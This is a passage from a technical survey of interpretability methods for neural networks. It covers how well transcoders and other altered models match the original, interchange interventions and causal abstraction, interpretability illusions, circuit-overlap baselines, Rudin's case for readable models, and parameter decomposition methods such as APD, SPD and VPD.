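| Output agreement on familiar inputs | Large errors on ordinary data | Any other mechanism with the same outputs | Simplified attention matched nearly 100% of predictions, per-layer transcoders 98.7% on narrow prompts, and a cross-layer transcoder 50% on harder tokens |
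| Output agreement on new inputs | Shortcuts that work only on familiar data | Different mechanisms that generalize alike | Simplified attention did worse on unseen bracket patterns, and GPT-2 XL without normalization failed on 3 of 10,000 sequences |
| Matched interventions | Mechanisms that would respond differently to the changes tried | Responses to other changes | Steering through a bridge worked for two hand-picked channels; cross-layer transcoders matched fairly well after one layer and worse after several |
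| Hybrid passes | Steps that happen at very different layers | Different methods within one sublayer | Bridge training minimizes this error directly, so a low value is weak evidence |
| Jacobian match | Dependence on the wrong inputs | Responses to large changes | Similarity was about 0.3 in one late layer of Gemma 3 4B |
| Circuit overlap | Complete reorganization | Whether the shared parts do the same job | GPT-2 with sparse attention kept 40–50% of its important heads but only 5–10% of its strongest links |
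| Stability across seeds | Accidents of the random starting weights | Mistakes that every run makes | In TopK transcoders, most features that copy neurons recurred, and few others did |

### Why 98.7% and 50% are not comparable

When Ameisen and colleagues gave per-layer and cross-layer transcoders the same test, the cross-layer ones matched the original model more often. So the difference between the two agreement figures, 98.7% for per-layer transcoders and 50% for cross-layer ones, comes at least partly from the prompts, and it doesn't show that per-layer transcoders are far better.

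Mao and colleagues used narrow memory prompts with a fixed opening, while Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. Confidence matters because two models agree on the most probable token as long as the replacement's error is smaller than the gap between the original's top two logits. Suppose the replacement shifts that gap by 0.5:

| | Easy token | Hard token |
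|---|---|---|
| Original's top two probabilities | 0.95 and 0.02 | 0.40 and 0.30 |
| Gap between their logits | 3.86 | 0.29 |
| Gap in the replacement model | 3.36 | −0.21 |
| Same most probable token? | yes | no |

A replacement model's agreement with the original depends on the mix of easy and hard tokens in the test. If it agrees on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones, it scores 89% on text where four tokens in five are easy, but 50% on text where all are hard. A fair comparison of scores therefore needs the same prompts, as well as a baseline. If the original chose the same command on 90% of the memory prompts, a replacement that always produced that command would score 90% on them.

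The result also depends on how researchers run the replacement model. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways: giving each transcoder the original model's activations, giving it activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders, and replacing only a single layer. A replacement that exactly reproduced each MLP's computation would give similar results all three ways, so a large difference suggests that the replacement is inexact. But similar results don't establish that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. The cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step in the XOR network would pass this check because it reconstructed both MLPs perfectly.

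### Two explanations of one behaviour

Scientists faced this problem long before they had neural networks to study. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) recounts how Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs shocks they couldn't control, and the dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, the usual explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. But passivity could also be the default response to prolonged shock, and animals could learn to suppress that response if they can end the shocks. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment, and researchers told them apart only by intervening in rats' brains.

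Šekrst and Geld argue that output tests leave the same ambiguity about altered models. Their example of a better test is an experiment in which Anthropic's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the team replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had stood for something other than Texas, the replacement would probably not have produced California's capital.

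Šekrst and Geld also write that a cross-layer transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's. This is unfair to Ameisen and colleagues, who use "faithful" to mean agreement under interventions, but the criticism does apply to some later work. Mao and colleagues describe ablating features in the replacement model with attention held fixed, so their results mainly show how the replacement responds.

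Researchers could also hold the altered model to a weaker standard. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) draws on constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory has to fit all the available observations but need not be true of anything unobservable. On this view, a surrogate must exactly reproduce every recorded output of the original, but it makes no claim about the mechanism. That is a reasonable standard for a summary of behaviour, but a poor reason to give up on mechanisms, because researchers can observe and change a network's internal activations.

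### Interchange interventions

The most exact statement of "same mechanism" comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Let N be a network and A a simpler algorithm with named intermediate variables. A map τ translates groups of N's activations into values of A's variables. A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every change i that researchers could make to those activations,

τ(N after change i) = A after change τ(i)

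Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. They use activation patching to copy some of the network's activations from its run on one input into its run on another, make the matching swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

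A post by Evan on the online forum LessWrong illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose we want to know what a component M contributes. One hypothesis is that M computes a + b and a later layer adds c. Another is that M computes b + c and a later layer adds a. Both predict the right total on every ordinary input. We can separate them by running the network on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with M's activation copied from a run on other numbers:

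| Hypothesis | M copied from 10, 20, 40 | M copied from 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| M computes a + b | 30 + 3 = 33 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| M computes b + c | 60 + 1 = 61 | 11 + 1 = 12 |

With 10, 20 and 40, an output of 33 supports the a + b hypothesis, 61 supports the b + c hypothesis, and any other number refutes both. With 4, 5 and 6, both hypotheses predict 12, so an experiment that used only this pair would give both 100% accuracy. High accuracy is strong evidence only if the rival explanations disagree on some of the swaps.

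An altered model can take the place of A, with τ as the map that connects the two models, such as a bridge or a transcoder's encoder. If every swap at every shared step gave matching results, the two models would take the same steps at that level of detail. The bridge and transcoder experiments cover only a small part of this, since they included a limited number of changes and the effects did not match exactly.

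Perfect accuracy is also uncommon when people write the hypothesized algorithm by hand. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites about 85% for an account of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. The paper adds that even 100% establishes faithfulness only for the interventions that researchers performed.

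Causal scrubbing, the stricter test that Gao and colleagues' circuits didn't fully pass, makes changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. If M computes a + b, its activation on 3, 0, 7 should be interchangeable with its activation on 1, 2, 3, because the first two numbers add up to 3 in both. Copying the activation from the first input into a run on the second should leave the total at 6. If M computed b + c instead, the total would change to 8. The full test makes many such swaps at once, randomizes everything outside the hypothesis, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. A large drop shows the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. A small drop is weaker evidence that it's right, because performance is an average, and swaps that help on some inputs can offset swaps that do harm on others.

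### Many explanations of one small network

Even strict tests can accept several incompatible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network that computes XOR from two inputs. It has two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit. They searched in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed. 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.
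- *Algorithm first.* They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and both algorithms fitted.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

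These counts probably overstate the problem for larger tasks. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the small amounts of noise Méloux and colleagues added, so many explanations can fit. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network to compute up to four logic gates at once, although adding more gates made no clear difference. Some of the 85 circuits may also be redundant parts of the network that can each compute XOR alone, in which case they don't conflict. Explanations that assign different gates to the same neurons are harder to reconcile.

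The ambiguity remains in a somewhat more realistic setting. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Those layers had only three neurons each before the output, so we can't infer from this count how many explanations would fit a language model.

*Poking and editing the circuits*, part of a series on a similar toy network, reports that tests of inputs and outputs could not show which of its two best circuits was the better explanation. Some circuits that matched the full network in one range of inputs diverged from it in another.

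Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit solves the problem, since having one fewer node is a weak reason to choose one explanation over a completely different one. They suggest stricter tests that require a circuit to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider that no test may settle the matter, and compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different quantities but predict the same motion.

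When an altered model suggests mechanism M, researchers should therefore test the original model for both M and a rival mechanism, ideally one suggested by a different kind of altered model. Passing an interchange test for M alone is not enough. The verb features in the software-licence example were found this way, because per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave different graphs.

### When a successful swap misleads

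Researchers often swap a direction in activation space instead of a whole component, because a model may spread a concept over many neurons. If u_A and u_B are the activations on two inputs and v is a direction of length 1, the swap gives

u_new = u_A + ((u_B − u_A) · v) v

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that such a swap can produce the expected output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. Their example, as Wu and colleagues describe it, is a network with three neurons that copies its input x to its output:

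activations = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

Neuron 3 carries the signal. Neuron 1 also holds x, but the output ignores it, and neuron 2 is always 0. Suppose we swap one direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| Direction swapped | Activations after the swap | Output | Output if only the part that affects the output is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
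| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 |
| Equal mix of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 |

Both swaps change the output to 5, as we would expect if each direction carried the number. But the mix works only because neuron 1 contains x and the swap moves some of that signal into neuron 2, which then affects the output for the first time. Anyone who tested only the mix would conclude that neurons 1 and 2 carry the number.

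Makelov and colleagues proposed a check for such cases. They split a direction into a part that the next weights cancel out and a part that affects the output, then repeat the swap with only the second part. If the effect mostly disappears, they count the result as an illusion. The last column shows why Wu and colleagues object. Neuron 3 is clearly the right answer, but it fails the check because the output rises only from 1 to 1.8. The misleading mix does slightly better by the same calculation.

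These figures depend on the length of the part of the direction that affects the output. That part is shorter than the original direction, and Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it, because both rows then give 5. With or without rescaling, the check doesn't single out the misleading direction here.

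Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. On sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, swapping the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead judged the swaps by how far they moved the two names' logits. Wu and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the search had found no relevant structure. They also reject the word "illusion" for such effects, which they regard as facts about how a network spreads information over its neurons.

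Their criticism of the check is sound, but the underlying worry remains. Either direction can be used to control the network, but the mix would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally copies a number. Altered models make this mistake more likely because training can favour features that produce the right output through neurons that the original leaves idle, as in the toy example of an end-to-end autoencoder.

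Checking whether a swap pushes any neuron outside its normal range is a partial safeguard. It would catch the mix, which sets neuron 2 to 2 although that neuron is 0 on every input. But it can miss unusual combinations of values. Swapping neuron 3 keeps each neuron within its range but gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because neurons 1 and 3 are always equal in ordinary runs.

### Overlap depends on what is counted

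Comparing two models' circuits directly avoids these problems with interventions, but the result depends heavily on the method of comparison. Sheng and Fu trained versions of a transformer to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. One version was dense, and the others had between 25% and 90% of their weights held at zero. They mainly compared the dense version with the 75% version. They listed the ten most important items in each circuit, then divided the number of items on both lists by the number of distinct items across the two lists.

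| Items compared | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, equal scores ranked in numerical order | 0.666 | about 0.005 |
| Attention heads, equal scores ranked at random | 0.028 | about 0.005 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |

The baseline for heads is the overlap between two random sets of ten out of the model's 1,024 heads. An overlap of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten, was not strong evidence of a shared circuit because many heads had exactly the same score. When Sheng and Fu ranked the tied heads in numerical order, the same low-numbered heads tended to appear on both lists. When they ranked the tied heads randomly, without changing the circuits or scores, the two lists shared about one head in every two comparisons.

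Sheng and Fu then scored individual weights with a different method that produced no ties among the top ten heads. The overlap between heads was 0.00585, close to the random baseline of 0.00534. Ablating the highest-ranked weights still did more harm than ablating comparable random ones in 16 of 18 cases, so the scores did identify weights that mattered.

Low overlap in head numbers doesn't prove that the models use different mechanisms. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 7 in one model could do the same job as head 52 in a separately trained model. Comparing heads by number makes most sense when one model starts from the other's weights, as with GPT-2 and its sparse-attention version. For separately trained models, researchers first have to match heads by what they do.

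Sheng and Fu define a bridge node as one that belongs to the circuit for a proof combining several rules but to none of the circuits for the individual rules. These nodes are unrelated to the bridges between dense and weight-sparse models. Ablating them in one of the sparse models reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, but left accuracy on single-rule proofs at 99.5% or higher. The nodes therefore do something specific to combining rules, although the study found no stable answer to whether the dense and sparse models share a circuit.

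They recommend that anyone who reports a circuit also state how they extracted it, what they compared, how they broke ties and what overlap to expect by chance.

### Floors, ceilings and fine-tuning controls

An overlap of 7% or a similarity of 0.3 means little without a baseline, such as the result for random pairings. Draye and colleagues measured this baseline for sparse attention and found that randomly matched heads shared 2–5% of their links. Stanton and colleagues made a similar comparison by testing whether a surrogate also agreed with a model it had never imitated.

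The ceiling is the result for copies of the original that researchers have retrained without altering them. Two such copies also differ, so it would be unreasonable to expect an altered model to match the original more closely than they match each other. We can place a result between the two:

relative match = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For sparse attention, the midpoints of the reported ranges are 7.5% for the observed overlap and 3.5% for the floor. The conclusion depends on how much an ordinary GPT-2 trained for the same time would overlap with the original. If it shared 12% of its links, the relative match would be 4/8.5, or 0.47, and much of the change would come from the extra training. If it shared 60%, the relative match would be 4/56.5, or 0.07, and sparse attention would have reorganized the model almost completely.

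The method of analysis also limits how much similarity a test can find. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the top groups of connections overlapped by 0.78–0.80. But at 75% sparsity, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77, so this figure is little evidence of how repeatable the extraction is. Features varied more between training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different starting weights, recurring features produced 30% of the feature activity with 32,000 features, and only 14% with a million. A feature-by-feature comparison of two different models is unlikely to find a closer match.

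If the alteration involves fine-tuning, researchers also need a control that is an otherwise unaltered copy of the original network with the same fine-tuning, like the one used for GPT-2 without layer normalization.

### Networks with known circuits

All these controls compare one unknown mechanism with another. A more direct test is to apply a method to a network whose mechanism is known and check whether the altered model shows that mechanism. Researchers used this test to discover that a cross-layer transcoder could skip a step.

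Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what each part does. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method that works on a compiled network could fail on an ordinary model.

Interchange intervention training gives more realistic weights. Researchers choose an algorithm, decide which part of the network should carry out each step, and train the network by gradient descent to respond to swaps as the algorithm would. Gupta and colleagues, who created the benchmark InterpBench, found that networks trained this way could also use parts that had no role in the algorithm. They therefore added a third term to the loss:

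L = w₁ L_task + w₂ L_swap + w₃ L_unused

L_task is the error on ordinary inputs, and L_swap is the network's disagreement with the algorithm after a swap. L_unused is the error after swapping a part that the algorithm doesn't use, which should leave the answer unchanged. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. InterpBench contains 17 trained networks, including one for a version of the Ann-and-Tom task.

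Evan noticed a possible loophole in the third term. Gupta and colleagues swapped one unused part at a time, so two unused heads could learn to compensate for each other, and neither swap would reveal them. Evan's version includes each unused part in the swap with probability one half, so sometimes both heads change together. The same precaution applies to any test that ablates components one by one, because a component can look unimportant when another compensates for its loss.

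A method that finds the right circuit in a small network with a known mechanism may still fail on a language model, which is much larger and may spread its computations over many components. Failure on the small network is more informative, because it leaves little reason to trust the method's circuits where nobody can check them.

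## Using the altered model itself, or splitting the original weights

Researchers can check an altered model against a known mechanism only in small networks. With larger ones, they can avoid the comparison in two ways. One is to deploy the altered model in place of the original, so that any explanation is about the system in use. The other is to leave the original's weights unchanged and write them as a sum of simpler parts.

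### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models wherever mistakes can seriously harm people, as in bail decisions or medicine. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret. The argument runs roughly as follows:

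1. A readable stand-in cannot match a black box on every input. If it did, people could use the stand-in and discard the black box.
2. A stand-in that agrees with the black box almost everywhere may still use different features.
3. People who rely on a black box and a stand-in have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.
4. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.
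5. Therefore, people should use a readable model for such decisions from the start.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could rely on race, which correlates with age and criminal history, even if COMPAS does not. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study shows the opposite error, with the most trusted imitations leaving out race although the original used it.

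COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, each defendant's record has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

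The first premise is too strong. It holds for a separate stand-in model, but a better-organized description of the original model's own weights could match the original everywhere and still be useful. Parameter decomposition aims to produce such a description.

### The objections about cost and capability

Readable models can be expensive to find. The algorithm behind the three rules, CORELS, looks for the list that minimizes

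share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule must prevent errors on at least 1% of cases to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS can rule out huge groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin accepts that many organizations lack the staff to build such models, but argues that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

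A harder objection to answer is about capability, since black boxes may find subtle patterns that nobody would think to build into a readable model. Rudin replies that a readable model "might also locate the same pattern", but this is a conjecture, and the evidence for it comes from structured data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data helped much more. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages on images. Text, like images, doesn't come as a table of meaningful features, and no short list of rules can write a computer program, so the fourth premise doesn't carry over to language models.

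Among the altered language models, OLMo-7B with sparse attention has about 5% higher perplexity, while weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute. The penalty seems to grow with readability, since sparse attention and concept layers leave most of the network as dense as before, while weight sparsity makes some individual connections readable.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the company's larger readable models separate human concepts more cleanly and learn them more reliably than its smaller ones. If so, size itself is not an obstacle to readability. But the finding doesn't show how much capability these models lose by being readable.

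Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Such a ban would have little effect on language models today, because the readable versions still perform worse or need more compute. Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. That would be more useful here, since it would show buyers how far the readable models fall short.

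### What deployment leaves unsolved

Anyone can apply the three rules by hand, so the rules are both the explanation and the computation. A language model with sparse attention or a concept layer still does billions of multiplications per token, so researchers need a further method to explain it, and that method can be wrong. Drori's pruned circuits looked readable but misdescribed the weight-sparse models they came from, which Drori attributes to the pruning rather than to sparse training. In the bird example, the concept layer did determine the answer, but the value it labelled as belly colour encoded the species.

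Anyone who deploys an altered model also gets its faults. For example, the first version of GPT-2 XL without layer normalization usually works but fails badly on a few inputs that the original handles well.

The new explanation also isn't certain to apply to other models. If a company replaces its chatbot with a more legible one and then has to investigate dangerous advice the old one gave, the new model is only a stand-in, with all the usual problems. An explanation of one version may also not hold for the next, since fine-tuning alone weakened the confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium.

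### Splitting a matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and looks for parts P₁, P₂ and so on that add up to its weights:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The simplest kind of part is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which takes the dot product of the input with v and outputs u scaled by that amount.

Many different sets of parts have the same sum. Take a layer that copies two numbers, a and b, unchanged. One way to split it is into a part that copies a and a part that copies b. Another is into a part that writes the average of a and b in both places, and a part that adds half of a − b to the first place and subtracts it from the second. Both splits are exact, but they need different numbers of parts:

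| Input | Parts needed if each copies one number | Parts needed if one writes the average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Which split is simpler depends on the inputs the network usually gets, so a method has to learn from data as well as from the weights.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part is as large as the whole network, so that it can span several layers. Training repeats these steps:

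1. It penalizes the squared difference between the network's weights θ and the sum of the parts. The paper calls this loss faithfulness.
2. For each input x, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, and picks the k most important.
3. It runs the network with only those k parts, whose sum is κ(x), and penalizes any difference from the original's output.
4. It penalizes the singular values of the active parts, which favours parts that use few directions in few layers.

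As formulas, the three losses are

L_faithfulness = mean of (θ − Σ_c P_c)²

L_minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

L_simplicity = Σ over active parts, layers and singular values s of |s|^p

where D measures the difference between two outputs and p is between 0 and 1. The minimality loss compares only outputs, so the active parts could produce the right answer by a different computation. The paper acknowledges this, and in some experiments the team also trained hidden activations to match.

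They tested APD on the small network that squeezes five features into two dimensions and recovers them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W handles one feature. When only the third feature is present, the network uses only the third column, so the natural parts are five matrices that each keep one column and set the rest to zero. Singular value decomposition could not find them because W has rank 2, so it would yield at most two parts. APD found all five in almost exactly the right directions, but each was about 11% too short. The parts still added up to W, so the missing pieces of each column had to be in other parts. Parts can therefore sum exactly to the original weights even when every part is slightly wrong.

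### Stochastic parameter decomposition

APD needs a lot of memory, depends on approximate gradients, and works only if researchers choose k well. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one parts, and may use more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. It replaces the fixed k with a learned score:

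1. A small network predicts the importance g of each part on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
2. The method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each part and sets the part's strength to m = g + (1 − g)r. A necessary part always runs at full strength, while a removable one can have any strength.
3. It runs the network with these strengths and penalizes any change in the output.
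4. It penalizes high importance scores, since otherwise the small networks could call every part necessary.

The full loss is

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ D(f(x; W′), f(x; W)) + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ Σ_c |g_c|^p

L_layerwise makes the same output comparison, but with random strengths in only one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy. The β values set how much each term counts.

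Scaling parts by random strengths can reveal parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so they would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together. But at strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, their joint effect is 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 instead of 0, and the loss rises.

On the network with five features, SPD's parts matched the columns in direction and came within 1% of the right length on average. The team then inserted a layer that copies its two inputs, like the one in the table. SPD could have used 20 parts for this layer but used only two, while APD failed on this network. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into narrower features, but in SPD, extra parts would keep the total from matching the original weights without making any input simpler to process.

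Another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, shows how much the learned scores matter. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the matrix leading out of them into about 100 parts, whereas SPD found 50 that always act together, in effect a single block. Nobody knew beforehand which split was right. The SPD paper favors the single block and attributes APD's result to its choice of k. Its reasons are good, since SPD's parts also reproduced each neuron's contribution more accurately. But both methods trained their parts to add up to the same weights, so checking the sum could not show which split was right.

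### What an exact sum guarantees

If the parts sum exactly to the original weights, running them all together is the same as running the original model on any input, including unfamiliar text. Removing a part also edits the original model, so researchers can observe the effect there directly.

The guarantee doesn't extend to any smaller selection of parts, and explaining a particular output always uses such a selection. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with a useless decomposition. Each training text gets an invented part that reproduces the model's output on that text and is labeled important only there. One last part equals whatever is left over. The parts sum exactly to the original weights and only one is active at a time, but the result is a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the model.

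Their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), guards against this by testing harsher combinations. It gives the unimportant parts random strengths, but also searches for the strengths that do the most damage and trains the parts to withstand them. The invented parts would fail this test, because switching on the part for one text would normally disrupt the output on another.

VPD also includes a remainder in each layer, which is the original matrix minus the sum of the learned parts. The parts and remainder therefore add up exactly to the original matrix however poor the parts are, just as error terms guarantee an exact match in a local replacement model. But VPD treats the remainder, unlike an error term, as unimportant on every input, so training penalizes the decomposition if removing the remainder changes the output.

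The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average of 205 were active at each token. With the remainder removed, the losses were:

| Parts in use | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All learned parts | 2.72 |
| Random strengths for unimportant parts | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
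| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Together, the learned parts are an excellent copy of the original model. The selections of parts that would appear in an explanation are noticeably worse. Their loss of 2.94 equals the loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

The gap is larger under deliberate attack. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 when the search for damaging strengths ran for 20 steps, 3.8 at 80 steps and 40.2 at 320. Some combinations of parts that VPD labels unimportant therefore destroy the output. Perfect resistance may be the wrong goal, because a long search can add up many tiny, accidental effects. In a comment on Drori's post, one of the developers says they limit this by making the search choose one setting for a whole batch of texts. They don't yet know how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

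Splitting the weights into a sum of parts doesn't split the nonlinear steps, so it doesn't determine how much each part contributes to a neuron's output. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their graphs of how parts influence one another don't yet explain the full computation. The method is also weak at separating parts that are always active together. In a forum post about the work, *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers says it would struggle to separate circuits used at every position of every text.

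Replacing all four MLPs with VPD raised the loss less than replacing them with transcoders that had similar numbers of active units. This advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective, though VPD did better on tests that differed from its training.

### Larger models and looser sums

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) had already extended SPD to small transformers. As of late 2026, the four-layer model appears to be the largest language model that researchers have split throughout while requiring the parts to sum to the weights. Even there, they left out the table that turns tokens into vectors and decomposed only the other 28 million parameters. Work on larger models relaxes the sum or covers a single matrix:

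| Method | All attention and MLP matrices | One matrix | Do the parts sum to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | Four-layer model, 67 million parameters | Qwen 3 8B, with unreadable parts | Yes, with a remainder |
| Activation-supported decomposition | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 3 8B | Not required |
| Sparse weight decomposition | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3.5-27B | Approximately |

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) developed the activation-supported version in *Weights Read and Write Features*. This version trains rank-one parts to reproduce a matrix's output on the model's actual activations, and switches each part on when a matching feature is active. The method is close to training a transcoder, which the paper shows is a special case of it, but it loses the guarantee about unfamiliar inputs.

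Cao and colleagues measured readability by showing a language model four texts on which a part was active and one from another part, then asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For one matrix in Qwen 3 8B, the language model succeeded 57% of the time with the new parts and 22% with VPD's. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, one matrix at a time, so its developers might have gotten better results. But Yan and colleagues found that standard VPD could not reproduce a single GPT-2 matrix accurately enough for a fair comparison. The developers' view that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" therefore looks optimistic.

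Cao and colleagues also subtracted selected parts from Qwen's original weights. For a single target feature, this was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, but only about 5% of the total change in feature activity was in that feature.

Sparse weight decomposition, the method Yan and colleagues applied to GPT-2, replaces a matrix W with a product AB whose two factors have few nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one part that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. For typical activations h, the method minimizes

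average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B

It alternates between adjusting A with B fixed and adjusting B with A fixed. For one GPT-2 matrix, it reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders needed about a million.

AB can be a loose approximation of W. When A and B together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, the difference between AB and W was 41.5% as large as W. Fitting the weights directly, without any text, reduced this to 36.6% but made the model's predictions worse. An approximation closer to the original weights is therefore not necessarily closer to the original model's behaviour. An ordinary singular value decomposition reproduced W exactly but gave circuits with more connections.

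When Yan and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices, errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning then lowered it to 3.44, so much of the final model's performance comes from weights that changed after the split.

Yan and colleagues also used the direction that one part reads to edit an original matrix in the unmodified GPT-2, so that the model would favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The gap between the two logits grew by 0.216, and predictions on seven unrelated prompts hardly changed (average KL divergence of 0.00004). This is direct evidence that the direction is useful for targeting an edit in the original model. It doesn't show what the part normally writes, because they chose the output direction themselves.
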